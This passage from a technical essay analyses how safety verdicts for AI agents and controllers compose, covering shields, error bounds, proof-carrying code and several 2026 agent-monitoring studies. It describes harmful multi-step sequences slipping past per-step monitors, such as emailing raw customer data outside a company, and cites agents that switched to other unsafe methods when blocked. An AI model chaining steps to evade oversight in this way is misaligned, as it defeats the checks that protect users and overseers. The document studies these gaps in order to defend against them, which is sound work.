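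The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region, so membership of that region is an invariant. Every state in the region also has at least one permitted action, since the elimination would otherwise have removed that state. Alshiekh and colleagues use these two facts to prove that the shield always has an action to permit.

Predictive control engineers need the same property and call it recursive feasibility. A predictive controller plans a limited time ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again from the new state. The method is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan now guarantees having one the next time the controller plans.

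Looking ahead is not enough by itself. Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the controller plans two seconds ahead, requiring only d ≥ 0. Keeping constant speed is acceptable, because the car would cover 40 m and have 5 m left. After the first second, it is 25 m away and still moving at 20 m/s. Even under full braking, it would travel 30 m in the next two seconds, so no acceptable plan exists.

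The usual fix is to require that each plan end in a recoverable state. The constant-speed plan ends with v = 20 and d = 5, and the controller rejects it because 400 ≤ 50 is false. Full braking for two seconds ends with v = 10 and d = 15, and the controller accepts it because 100 ≤ 150 is true. After one second of this plan, the controller can continue with the rest of it and then keep braking, so at least one acceptable plan remains.

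### The cost in permitted actions

An invariant strong enough to keep the system recoverable rules out some actions that would have done no harm. For example, the car travelling at 20 m/s may not accelerate when it is 65 m from the obstacle. A second later it would be 44 m away and need 48.4 m to stop, but it would not hit the obstacle if the obstacle moved away in time.

This is partly due to the time between the controller's decisions. A car travelling at 20 m/s can accelerate from about 42.8 m away if the controller decides every tenth of a second, compared with 69.4 m if it decides once a second.

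Uncertainty about the environment also makes a shield more restrictive. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 liters flow out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The level could rise by 6 liters in that time, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 liters. Opening it at 95 would be harmless if inflow and outflow both happened to be 1 liter a second, but the shield has to allow for the worst case.

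Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more actions than necessary, given its simplified model of the environment. For any blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model and all observations so far in which that action risks a violation, whatever the learner does afterward.

Feng and colleagues build shields that do this while the system runs. In one example, a train's acceleration differs from the commanded acceleration in a way the designer doesn't know, and measurements gradually narrow the range of possible differences. If the car's designer could count on braking at only 4 m/s², the car would need 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Measurements that established 5 m/s² would reduce this to 40 m. Feng and colleagues require that better knowledge can only add to the set of states considered safe, never remove any.

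### Adding up error probabilities

For many systems, no action is certain to keep the state recoverable. A classical shield rejects any action with even a tiny chance of eventual disaster, so it may block most actions in these systems, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure at each step and track the total.

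Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, extend Hoare logic for this purpose. They attach a number β to each triple. The triple {P} S {Q} with error β means that if S starts in any state that satisfies P, the probability that Q is false afterward is at most β. Their rule for sequences is:

If {P} S₁ {R} with error β₁ and {R} S₂ {Q} with error β₂, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} with error β₁ + β₂.

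Q can be false at the end only if S₁ failed to establish R, or if S₁ established R and S₂ then failed to establish Q. The first has probability at most β₁ and the second at most β₂, so by the union bound, Q is false with probability at most β₁ + β₂. For a loop that makes at most k passes, each with error β, the bound is kβ.

The error bound grows quickly with the number of steps. With an error of 0.1% per step, the bound for 1,000 steps is 100%, which rules nothing out. If each step fails exactly 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With an error of 0.001% per step, the bound for 1,000 steps is 1%, and assuming independence hardly changes it.

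A prover who knows the number of steps can therefore start with the total error and divide it among them. Barthe and colleagues do this for an algorithm that protects people's privacy by adding random noise to each option's score, then picks the option with the highest noisy score. With 1,000 options and a total error of 1%, the noise in each score can have a 0.001% chance of exceeding its limit. This limit is only about 2.5 times as wide as the limit for a single option with an error of 1%.

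For a sequence that may go on forever, no fixed error per step is small enough, because the sum eventually passes 100%, so the errors have to shrink. If the first step has an error of 0.5% and each later step has half the error of the one before, the total never exceeds 1%, but few real systems become more reliable at that rate.

### Why the bound must hold for every state

The definition requires the error bound to hold from every state that satisfies the precondition, not just on average over those states. Suppose R allows 1,000 states, and S₂ always fails from one of them and never fails from the others. Testing S₂ once from each state gives a failure rate of 0.1%. But if S₁ always ends in the state from which S₂ fails, the sequence fails every time.

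Bounding the failure probability of S₂ from every state that satisfies R prevents this. The overall probability that S₂ fails is an average of its failure probabilities from those states, weighted by how likely S₁ is to produce each one. If none of those probabilities exceeds 0.1%, the average can't either, whatever the weights.

The requirement also covers an opponent who chooses later inputs after seeing earlier outputs, a case that Barthe and colleagues include in their logic. Meeting the requirement is much harder than achieving a good average on a set of test cases. This difficulty is an obstacle to quantitative guarantees about AI systems.

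Bounds of this kind also remove the need to assume independence for the 63% figure. Whatever happened earlier, each step that starts in a state satisfying its precondition has at least a 99.9% chance of success, so all 1,000 steps succeed with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Addition is simpler and gives a slightly looser bound, but the difference is negligible for small totals.

### Shields with a limit on total risk

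A ghost variable can hold the running total of error, just as it can hold the total an agent has spent. Barthe and colleagues use one to translate their triples into ordinary Hoare triples. Each random step adds its error to the variable, and the postcondition bounds the total by β.

Some practical shields don't track total risk. Heck and colleagues describe a common type that blocks an action if it raises the probability of disaster by more than a set factor. Each permitted action looks acceptable on its own, but the combined risk of several in a row can exceed any overall limit. In one of their examples, the limit is 10%, and the shield permits two actions that together exceed it. The second action is safe only if the system chose differently at the first step, so the current state alone isn't enough to determine whether it is safe.

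Keeping a total has its own drawback. Suppose a system moves at random to one of two states, each with probability 50%, and the overall limit on disaster is also 50%. In each state, it can take a harmless action or one that certainly leads to disaster. A system that would take the dangerous action in only one state stays within the limit, while one that would take it in both always ends in disaster. A shield observes only the state the system reaches, so it can't tell the two systems apart.

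If the shield permits the dangerous action in both states, it isn't safe. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a system that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and never interfere with a safe system. A shield that kept a running total would block the action in both states, since the action alone adds 100% to the total.

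Heck and colleagues also construct shields that guarantee the limit but permit more than such worst-case accounting does. In the example, such a shield could permit the dangerous action in the first state and block it in the second. The shield becomes more permissive as it processes records of past situations and actions, but it may need a very large number of records.

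## What a certificate that says only "safe" gives the next action

A bare "safe" verdict doesn't describe the state that results from an action. To use the verdict when checking the next action, a verifier has to turn it into a Hoare triple, and there are at least four reasonable choices of triple. In the table, A is the action, P is what the gatekeeper knew before it, and Bad is an assertion that describes the unacceptable states.

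| Meaning of "safe" | Triple | What the next action can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| nothing forbidden happens during A | {P} A {True} | no new fact |
| A does not end in a bad state | {P} A {¬Bad} | the state is not bad |
| A preserves a stated invariant I | {I} A {I} | I |
| all later effects of A are acceptable | {P} A {W} | W, which depends on the later actions |

### Nothing forbidden happens during the action

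The triple {P} A {True} is valid for every action, because True holds in every state. A verdict of "safe" must therefore get its meaning from a separate requirement about the run itself. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) made such a requirement precise for programs that users install in the kernel, the core of an operating system. They called their method proof-carrying code, because the user attaches a formal proof of safety to the program and the kernel checks the proof before running it.

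Necula and Lee define safety with an imaginary processor that tests every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. The proof shows that the program never gets stuck, so the real processor can run it without those tests. The kernel had to check the proof for each of their network filters only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user's entry consists of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not 0. The postcondition is "true", so it gives a later program no information about what the data word now contains.

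A verifier that has the list of forbidden operations can use it as a frame. Because the program can't write anywhere else in the kernel's memory, every earlier fact about the rest of that memory still holds. The list adds no new facts, and a verdict of "safe" that doesn't identify the list provides neither a frame nor new facts.

Necula and Lee also consider turning the tag into a semaphore, a lock that a program must take before it writes the data word. With the postcondition "true", a program could take the lock, write, and finish without releasing it. Every memory access would obey the rules, but the next program could not take the lock. Necula and Lee suggest a postcondition that requires the program to release the lock, so the next program can rely on finding it free.

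### The action does not end in a bad state

If Bad means that the account is overdrawn, this reading gives the withdrawal of 60 its original postcondition, b ≥ 0. That doesn't imply b ≥ 60, so a second withdrawal can't follow. Similarly, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, has not crashed, but no next action can prevent the crash.

Some actions need only ¬Bad as a precondition. For example, a deposit of 20 works from any balance of at least 0. If every available action works from every state that is not bad, and always leaves a state that is not bad, then ¬Bad is an invariant and the actions can run in any order. Establishing this requires checking every action, so a certificate for one of them is not enough.

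### The action preserves a stated invariant

If each certificate establishes {I} A {I} for the same I, any number of the actions can run in any order. The sequence is safe if the starting state satisfies I, I implies ¬Bad, and nothing else makes I false between actions. Certificates that say only "safe" then compose, because everyone already knows which triple "safe" stands for.

"Safe" has to stand for the same triple each time. Suppose an agent has a balance b of 500 and has spent a total s of 50. One gatekeeper approves actions that preserve b ≥ 0, and another approves actions that keep s ≤ 100. The first gatekeeper approves a payment of 60, which leaves b = 440 and s = 110. The second gatekeeper's certificate for the next action assumes s ≤ 100, which is now false. Both certificates contain only the word "safe", so a verifier can't detect the mismatch.

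It also matters whether the certificate covers every state that satisfies I or only the current one. From a balance of 100, a withdrawal of 60 leaves b ≥ 0 true. That establishes {b = 100} withdraw {b ≥ 0}, but not {b ≥ 0} withdraw {b ≥ 0}, which is false when b is 40. A gatekeeper that checks only the current balance has proved only the first triple, which can't be reused for a second withdrawal because b ≥ 0 doesn't imply b = 100.

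An action whose precondition is stronger than the invariant I can still be part of a sequence, but a preceding certificate that says only "safe" is not enough. For example, the withdrawal satisfies {b ≥ 0 ∧ b ≥ 60} withdraw {b ≥ 0}, so some earlier certificate must establish b ≥ 60.

### All later effects are acceptable

Some harm appears long after an action ends, so a gatekeeper might want "safe" to cover the future as well. The postcondition W then holds in the states from which everything that happens later is acceptable. Which states these are depends on what the gatekeeper assumes about later actions. Take one withdrawal of 60 from a balance of 100, where the goal is never to overdraw the account:

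| Assumption about later actions | Is the withdrawal acceptable? | Consequence for the next action |
|---|---|---|
| they may include any number of unchecked withdrawals | no, and no other balance would be enough | any action would be safe, but the gatekeeper never approves a first one |
| the only later action is a deposit of 20 | yes, since the balance goes to 40 and then 60 | only the deposit has a guarantee |
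| a gatekeeper will refuse any action that would overdraw the account | yes, since it can refuse everything | each action needs its own certificate |

The last assumption leads back to the set of recoverable states, from which some choice of actions stays safe. Being in that set can serve as an invariant, but the next verifier needs a definition of the set.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define safety in this forward-looking way. Their position paper proposes that AI systems in critical roles should have quantitative guarantees, which tests alone can't supply. The world model in their definition must cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to safety. The formal version has four parts:

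- A policy π takes the full sequence of past observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model.
- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

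The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range. The definition thus applies to a whole policy. The verifier examines all the later actions of the AI system, so "all future effects" has a definite meaning and there are no separate certificates to join. People and other complex systems will also act, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that lists a set of possible behaviors for them. The verifier must then establish safety for every behavior in the set, much as a rely condition covers every outside change that satisfies it.

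Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more gatekeeper-like arrangement, where the verifier must approve any output before it affects the world. The definition still applies if the output is a complete controller, but if it is a single action, ψ(π, m) is undefined until someone specifies the policy that will choose the remaining actions. The gatekeeper could assume that it will refuse every later action it can't verify, but this works only where refusing is safe.

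One of their proposals deals with this problem by limiting how long a guarantee has to cover. The operator runs the AI system for a fixed period, and if the verifier can't approve another one, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. They point out that nobody can simply disable the controller of a moving car, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that brings it to a safe state. The end of each period is then a join, where the period's postcondition must imply the backup's precondition. If the backup is full braking and the car is moving at 20 m/s, every period has to end at least 40 m from the obstacle.

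The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets a specification over n steps in a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90.5%. They recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if they appear.

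Verifying a whole policy at once may be too hard. Dalrymple and colleagues endorse an approach by Sanjit Seshia and others that divides the proof among components, with contracts at their interfaces. The proof can be divided by time as well as by space. A contract between two periods is an intermediate assertion, so dividing the proof by time brings back the problem of joining steps.

### Two withdrawals approved against the same balance

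Suppose an agent requests two withdrawals of 60 while the balance is 100. The gatekeeper checks both requests before either runs, and the agent then carries out every withdrawal that has a certificate.

| Meaning of "safe" | Verdict on each request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| the action touches no other account | safe | both run and the balance ends at −20 |
| the account is not overdrawn afterward | safe, since 100 − 60 = 40 | both run and the balance ends at −20 |
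| the action preserves b ≥ 0 from every state where it holds | refused | neither runs |
| later effects are acceptable, if nobody else withdraws | safe | both run, and each makes the other's assumption false |
| later effects are acceptable, even after another withdrawal of 60 | refused, since this needs b ≥ 120 | neither runs |

Under the stated assumption, every "safe" in the table is correct for a withdrawal that starts from 100. The overdraft happens because the second withdrawal starts from 40, and its certificate doesn't limit the approval to a starting balance of 100. Certificates with the precondition b ≥ 60 and the exact postcondition b = B − 60 would have exposed the problem before anything ran.

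Refusing both requests is safe but wasteful, since the account has enough money for one of them. The gatekeeper could instead approve a withdrawal that checks the balance when it runs, which preserves b ≥ 0. It could also keep a running total of the money it has approved. After approving the first request, it would count only 40 as available and refuse the second. Its verdicts could then stay as they are, because the gatekeeper would store the missing information itself.

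### When a bare verdict is enough

This last repair suggests the best argument for bare verdicts. A postcondition is a partial description of a state. A verifier that can read the whole state just before the next action has at least as much information as any postcondition could convey, so it needs none from the previous certificate. If it reads b = 40, it can refuse a withdrawal of 60 regardless of how the balance got there. If it also has a full record of past actions, it can enforce rules such as the ban on sending email after reading a confidential file. Each certificate then only has to permit the action about to run.

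The argument assumes that the verifier can observe everything relevant. That assumption may fail if an agent acts on a remote server whose state the verifier can't read, or holds a copy of a confidential file that a colleague's program gave it. The record also has to cover every way of reading a file or sending a message, as Schneider required of monitors.

The relevant state must also stay the same between the check and the action. The two withdrawals violate this condition, although the gatekeeper read the true balance both times. The verifier also needs a statement of what each action requires. A reading of b = 40 is useless without the requirement that the withdrawal needs 60, so this arrangement replaces the previous action's postcondition but not the next action's precondition.

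Finally, the argument holds only if a good option remains. If the car can no longer stop in time, even perfect knowledge of the state doesn't help. An earlier check has to keep the car in states it can recover from, and that requires an assertion about the future as well as knowledge of the current state.

### Evidence from AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 examine how often a harmful sequence gets through when each step is approved separately. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent based on the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. Repeated runs produced 357 traces, or records of the agent's actions, averaging 8.3 steps each. In a typical violation, the agent reads customer records, saves some of them to a working file, and emails a summary outside the company with the raw data included.

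Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks three facts about the run so far: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The first two can never decrease, so they work like ghost variables that record the past. Twelve rules turn the three facts into a risk level, with "violated" as the highest. From 285 training traces, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how likely each risk level was to lead to a violation within a few steps, separately for four categories of task. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold.

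They compared it with simpler monitors on the other 72 traces, 38 of which contained a violation. Two of these monitors used another model, Claude Haiku, to judge each step.

| Monitor | Violations caught, of 38 | False alarms, of 34 safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| keywords in a single step | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| model judging one step with no memory | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| model judging a step with the last three actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
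| cumulative state and task category | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The model that judged steps without memory missed 18 of the 38 violations. Showing it the three most recent actions helped it catch only two more and caused three more false alarms. A short window can leave out the step that matters, and the model still has to infer which facts in the window are important.

The cumulative monitor's large lead is harder to interpret because the monitor also has the category of each task. All 100 research and communication traces contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging traces did. A rule that raised an alarm for every task in the first two categories, without looking at any actions, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97%), with 20 false alarms among the 171 safe traces (12%). That is about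 as good as the monitor's result on the test traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from tracking the state and how much from having the task category.

The labels are also coarse. They depend mainly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the labels don't capture whether an agent removed the private details before sending an email, so some of the labeled violations that the per-step judge missed may have been harmless. The same three facts define both the labels and the monitor's state, which favors the monitor.

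In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out scientific research, using 360 risky tasks from six fields. An existing system, SafeScientist, checks each call the agent makes to a tool, such as a database or a simulator. The researchers looked for what they call compositional escapes, where SafeScientist approved every call but the model GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. With the model Qwen2.5-72B as the agent, they found 80 of these sequences, which had only 3.5 calls on average and sometimes just two.

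SciTrace adds a check in which a language model assesses each proposed call together with all the earlier ones. This check flagged at least one call in 63 of the 80 escapes (78.8%). In one biology task, the agent retrieved a pathogen's genome, searched it for antibiotic-resistance genes, and then requested the structure of a resistance protein. SciTrace intervened at the third call and redirected the agent to a harmless organism.

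SciTrace gave a risk score of 0 to a sequence in which the agent looked up employees in a directory, matched them with a database of publications, and then retrieved their salary bands. Together the three calls built a sensitive profile of each person. SciTrace caught only 9 of 14 escapes in information science, and Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that their check suits dangerous laboratory work better than data leaks. A verifier with the full history can therefore still fail if no one has specified which combination of facts it should look for. A precondition on the salary query, requiring that no names had been retrieved earlier, would have identified this combination in advance.

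The 80 cases show that such sequences exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use, since the tasks were chosen for their risk. SafeScientist's score on them is zero by definition, because a case counted only if SafeScientist had approved every call. SciTrace also assesses whether the underlying request is harmful, so some of the 63 detections may depend little on the history of calls. The labels depend on GPT-4o. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. The extra checks made each run 37% to 44% slower.

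*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds the same gap in the wider literature. Monitoring during execution is the most mature way of enforcing safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study the survey describes, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed less than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they switched to other unsafe methods. This is only one study, and the survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

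### What a composable certificate should contain

A certificate that lets another verifier continue the proof must include the action's contract and the conditions under which the contract can be trusted. The table shows such a certificate for a withdrawal of 60, where B is the old balance, s is the total withdrawn so far, and T is the old value of s.

| Content | Example | What can go wrong without it |
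|---|---|---|
| action and arguments | withdraw 60 from account 17 | somebody attaches the approval to a withdrawal of 600 |
| precondition | b = B ∧ s = T ∧ b ≥ 60 | an approval given at b = 100 seems to apply at b = 40 |
| postcondition | b = B − 60 | the next verifier can't establish b ≥ 60 |
| frame | only b and s change | facts about other accounts are lost |
| history or running totals | s = T + 60 | many small withdrawals exceed a total limit |
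| assumptions about the surroundings | other processes only make deposits | another withdrawal makes the postcondition false |
| expiry | ten minutes after the withdrawal | a verifier relies on an assumption that no longer holds |
| error bound | at most 0.001% from any state that satisfies the precondition | nobody can bound the risk of a long sequence |
| version of the world model | bank rules, version 3 | the same name means different things in two certificates |

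To join two such certificates, a verifier first confirms that they use the same world model, or translates one into the terms of the other. Suppose version 3 of the bank's rules counts only completed payments, while version 4 also subtracts pending ones. With a pending payment of 50, a balance of 90 under version 3 is 40 under version 4. The assertion b ≥ 60 would then be true under version 3 and false under version 4, although both certificates call the balance b.

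The verifier then checks that the first withdrawal's postcondition implies the second's precondition. If the account starts at 150, the first withdrawal leaves b = 90, and deposits by other processes can only increase this, so b ≥ 60 still holds when the second withdrawal begins. The verifier also confirms that the second withdrawal will begin before the first certificate expires, and adds the two error bounds to get 0.002%. The expiry time is useful because the bank might be able to block other withdrawals for ten minutes, even if nobody can guarantee that other processes will never withdraw money.

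The certificate also needs evidence that the contract is true, such as a proof that the verifier can check. Without evidence, the table contains only the claims of whoever filled it in. If all actions use the same invariant, world model and assumptions about the surroundings, the gatekeeper can publish these once, and each certificate can refer to them instead of repeating them.

### Contracts in proof-carrying code

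*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies this kind of published policy to ML programs extended with code in another language. ML's type rules prevent a program from, for example, using an integer as a memory address, but the ML type checker can't examine the foreign code. Necula's safety policy for that code has two parts. The safety rules list the permitted operations and their preconditions. The interface gives the invariants that hold when the ML system calls the foreign code, and those the foreign code must establish before it returns or calls a function of the ML system.

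Necula's example is a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its precondition is that a certain processor register holds a list of the right type, and its postcondition is that the register holds an integer. The proof shows that the function satisfies both parts of the policy, reading only valid memory and meeting the postcondition if it finishes.

The proof checker returns only yes or no, but the calling program can rely on that answer because the host published the contract beforehand. The caller can safely treat the function's result as an integer, but it can't assume the integer is the correct sum, since a function that always returned 0 would satisfy the same contract. A program that needs the correct sum would require a stronger postcondition in the policy.

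The check also ties the certificate to the action, because the host computes from the code itself what the proof must establish. A proof about a different program therefore normally fails. If someone changes the code or the proof and the check still passes, the resulting code is safe under the policy.

### The Assurance Card

Koomullil's certificates for AI agents put the contract and the verdict in separate documents. The verdict is in the Assurance Card, which is meant to accompany each response from a language model in high-stakes use. The overall verdict can be certified, partial, residue (when only part of the answer or plan passes) or abstain. Other fields describe the evidence for the answer, its stability under rewording and the checks on any actions.

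The card records only three yes-or-no facts about an action: whether its precondition held, whether the agent stayed within budget, and whether the action passed the checks for forbidden operations. It has no field for a postcondition or a frame. The budget field, for instance, doesn't give the total spent so far, which a verifier needs to check the next payment.

In one of Koomullil's illustrations, an agent deletes old drafts and then merges the remaining notes into one document. The system blocks two of the nine deletions because the files belong to somebody else. The card's precondition field is still "true" because it covers only the steps that ran, including the merge, and each of their preconditions held. The field doesn't describe the files that remain, so a verifier can't use it to show that a later action's precondition holds.

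The missing details are in separate action certificates. Each contains the action and its arguments, the states before and after it, the full precondition and postcondition, and proofs that both hold. The card has only a digest of these certificates, a short code calculated from their contents. A verifier can use the digest to confirm that an action certificate is the original, but can't reconstruct the certificate from it. Koomullil also allows a provider to disclose only the parts of a card that a user may see. To use the card for the next action, a verifier therefore needs access to the linked certificates.

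The card does better at recording the conditions for trusting a result. It includes issue and expiry times, and digests that identify the version of the model, the prompt template and the source documents. But the built-in consistency check for the verdict "certified" does not cover the expiry time or the budget field, so a verifier that looked only at the verdict could accept an expired card. Koomullil deliberately leaves such limits to a separate acceptance policy, and a sample policy for agents rejects any card more than an hour old.

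Koomullil has implemented the action certificates in the proof checker Lean, but the card is so far only a written specification. Frames and rely-guarantee conditions for parallel agents are also only proposals. Until somebody implements them, a verifier must show by other means that facts from earlier certificates still hold when other agents can change the same files.

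## Checking the state before each action instead of proving the joins in advance

A verifier that can observe the state between two steps doesn't need to prove the join in advance. It tests the next action's precondition on the actual state, lets the action run, and tests the postcondition on the result. If a test fails, the program stops or tries something else.

When two withdrawals of 60 are made from a balance of 150, the verifier reads b = 90 after the first and allows the second, so the weak published contract no longer matters.

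### What a run-time check can promise

We can treat the check as a step of the program. Let check R do nothing when R is true and abort the program when R is false. The triple

{True} check R {R}

is valid for every assertion R, because a triple covers only runs that finish normally, and an aborted run doesn't. Inserting a check therefore repairs any failed join. For example, this triple is valid:

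{b ≥ 60} withdraw; check b ≥ 60; withdraw {b ≥ 0}

If the balance starts at 100, however, the program always aborts after one withdrawal. The check prevents an overdraft but can stop the program halfway, and the triple guarantees nothing about the state it stops in. Dijkstra's weakest precondition, which requires the program to finish, is b ≥ 120 with or without the check.

The two methods also link the steps differently:

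| | Advance proof | Run-time checks |
|---|---|---|
| Link between two steps | every state the postcondition allows meets the next precondition | the next step starts in the state where the last one ended, and this state meets its precondition |
| Runs covered | all runs from states that meet the first precondition | the run in progress |
| When the answer comes | before the first step | just before each step |
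| Promise | no later precondition will fail | no step ran while its precondition was false |
| Main assumption | the contracts are true and nothing interferes | the readings are correct and still current |

A run-time record can also confirm, for a single run, that the second step started in the state where the first one ended, which the composition rule assumes.

### A record that only tested results can enter

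Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a Hoare-style contract to each tool that an AI agent can call. Their system also keeps a symbolic state, which is a list of named values that it treats as trusted, such as location = New York. A tool call has four stages:

1. The agent describes what it needs, and a search returns ten candidate tools, ranked by relevance.
2. ToolGate removes every candidate whose precondition is false in the symbolic state.
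3. It runs one of the remaining tools and tests the result against that tool's postcondition.
4. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the symbolic state. If not, ToolGate discards the result, leaves the symbolic state unchanged and tries another candidate.

In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, which answers the question. But its postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result. A second tool returns the humidity as well, and its result passes. The first postcondition was stricter than the task needed, which here led to only one extra call.

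Discarding a tool's result does not undo the tool's effects outside the symbolic state. This is harmless if the tool only fetches a weather report. But if a payment service transfers the money and returns a receipt with a missing field, ToolGate's published algorithm would reject the receipt and try another payment tool. It has no step that reverses the first payment.

Liu and colleagues also sketch a proof that every run is safe. They call a step safe if, whenever the result passes the test, the postcondition holds and the symbolic state changes accordingly. ToolGate accepts a result only if the postcondition holds, so every step is safe in this sense by construction. Whether the tools do harm depends on what their contracts require.

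The evaluation measures how often agents complete their tasks. The table gives average success rates for the model GPT-5.2 on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses working online services:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls | 36.0% |
| ToolChain*, the strongest baseline | 51.5% |
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without precondition tests | 52.5% |
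| ToolGate without postcondition tests | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |

ToolGate beats ToolChain* by only a few tasks. In repository management it scores 45.5% against 39.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 33, and in financial analysis the difference is two out of 40. The drop from 57.0% to 37.6% when the tests are removed is more convincing, and a similar drop occurs with the model DeepSeek V3.2.

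Postcondition tests contribute more than precondition tests. One reason may be that tools often report success but return nothing. Across MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls, including 6.3% because the result was empty. Another 8.4% failed the precondition test because the agent had made up a value, such as a file identifier.

None of these figures measures safety. An agent that completes more tasks may also do more damage, and Liu and colleagues did not count harmful actions.

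### Linking recorded states

Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, tested contracts on actions that could do harm. The proposed trajectory certificate is a list of action certificates in which the state before each action must equal the state after the previous one. For the withdrawals from 150, the first certificate records a change from 150 to 90 and the second a change from 90 to 30, so the condition holds.

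Equality can reject a state that the logical link would accept. If someone deposits 50 between the withdrawals, the second starts from 140 and the certificates no longer link, although 140 is more than enough. A proof that uses b ≥ 60 as its intermediate assertion still applies after the deposit. But equality has the advantage of exposing any outside change to the recorded part of the state.

The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated folder where an agent based on GPT-5 could list, read, move and delete files. The conditions concerned a file's location, age and owner, and the number of deletions so far. Koomullil had planned to trick the agent with malicious instructions, but it refused more than 95% of them. He therefore inserted 18 hand-written unsafe proposals directly into the agent's runs, so the test measures the gatekeeper rather than the agent.

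| Gatekeeper | Unsafe proposals blocked, of 18 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| deny-list of forbidden text patterns | 5 (27.8%) |
| Hoare-style conditions | 12 (66.7%) |

None of the three blocked any of six legitimate proposals that would delete or change files. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the deny-list and the Hoare-style conditions overlap slightly. The result was also well below the 95% target Koomullil set before the test.

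Five of the six misses came from one sequence of six deletions in a task that allowed five. The gatekeeper permitted the first five and blocked the sixth. If the rule only limits the agent to five deletions, all six decisions were correct. But if a plan to delete six files is itself dangerous, the gatekeeper stepped in only after five files were gone.

A verifier with the whole plan could have refused the first deletion. Let d be the number of deletions so far. Each deletion requires d ≤ 4 and adds 1 to d, so working backward through six deletions gives d ≤ −1 at the start, which is impossible.

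The remaining miss was an attempt to move a recently changed file. By design, the rules for that task set no age condition on moving files, so the proposal broke no declared rule.

Koomullil also proved in Lean that every action in a valid trajectory certificate satisfies its declared conditions. The six misses don't contradict this theorem, because none violated a declared condition. Koomullil acknowledges that the theorem does not establish that the conditions are the right ones. It also concerns the states written in the certificate, so it applies to the actual files only if the record matches them. Since the system tests each postcondition after the action has run, a failed test prevents the certificate but not the action.

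### Finding out whether an action took effect

A tool's reply is not always reliable evidence of what the tool did. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four kinds of failure:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** a server makes a payment, but the agent stops waiting before the reply arrives.
- **Delayed visibility:** an update succeeds, but a copy of the database still returns the old value.
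- **Partial success:** a service creates an invoice record without the amount and reports success.
- **Stale conflict:** an action fails because another process has changed the state since the agent last read it.

An agent that treats a missing reply to a payment request as a failure may pay twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore have the agent test the postcondition before any retry. If the postcondition is true, the agent moves on; if it is false, the agent repeats the action; if it is unknown, the agent waits and tests again. Each retry carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and ignore it.

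They tried this in a simulator with two tasks and one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, running each setting 25 times. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, calls had a 35% chance of timing out after dispatch, and the other faults were less frequent.

| Task at the highest fault level | Measure | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
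|---|---|---|---|
| activate a customer | task completed | 64% | 100% |
| activate a customer | some action duplicated | 72% | 20% |
| record an invoice | task completed | 96% | 100% |
| record an invoice | some action duplicated | 76% | 20% |

A run that activates a customer can satisfy the formal postcondition and still send two welcome messages, because the postcondition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages.

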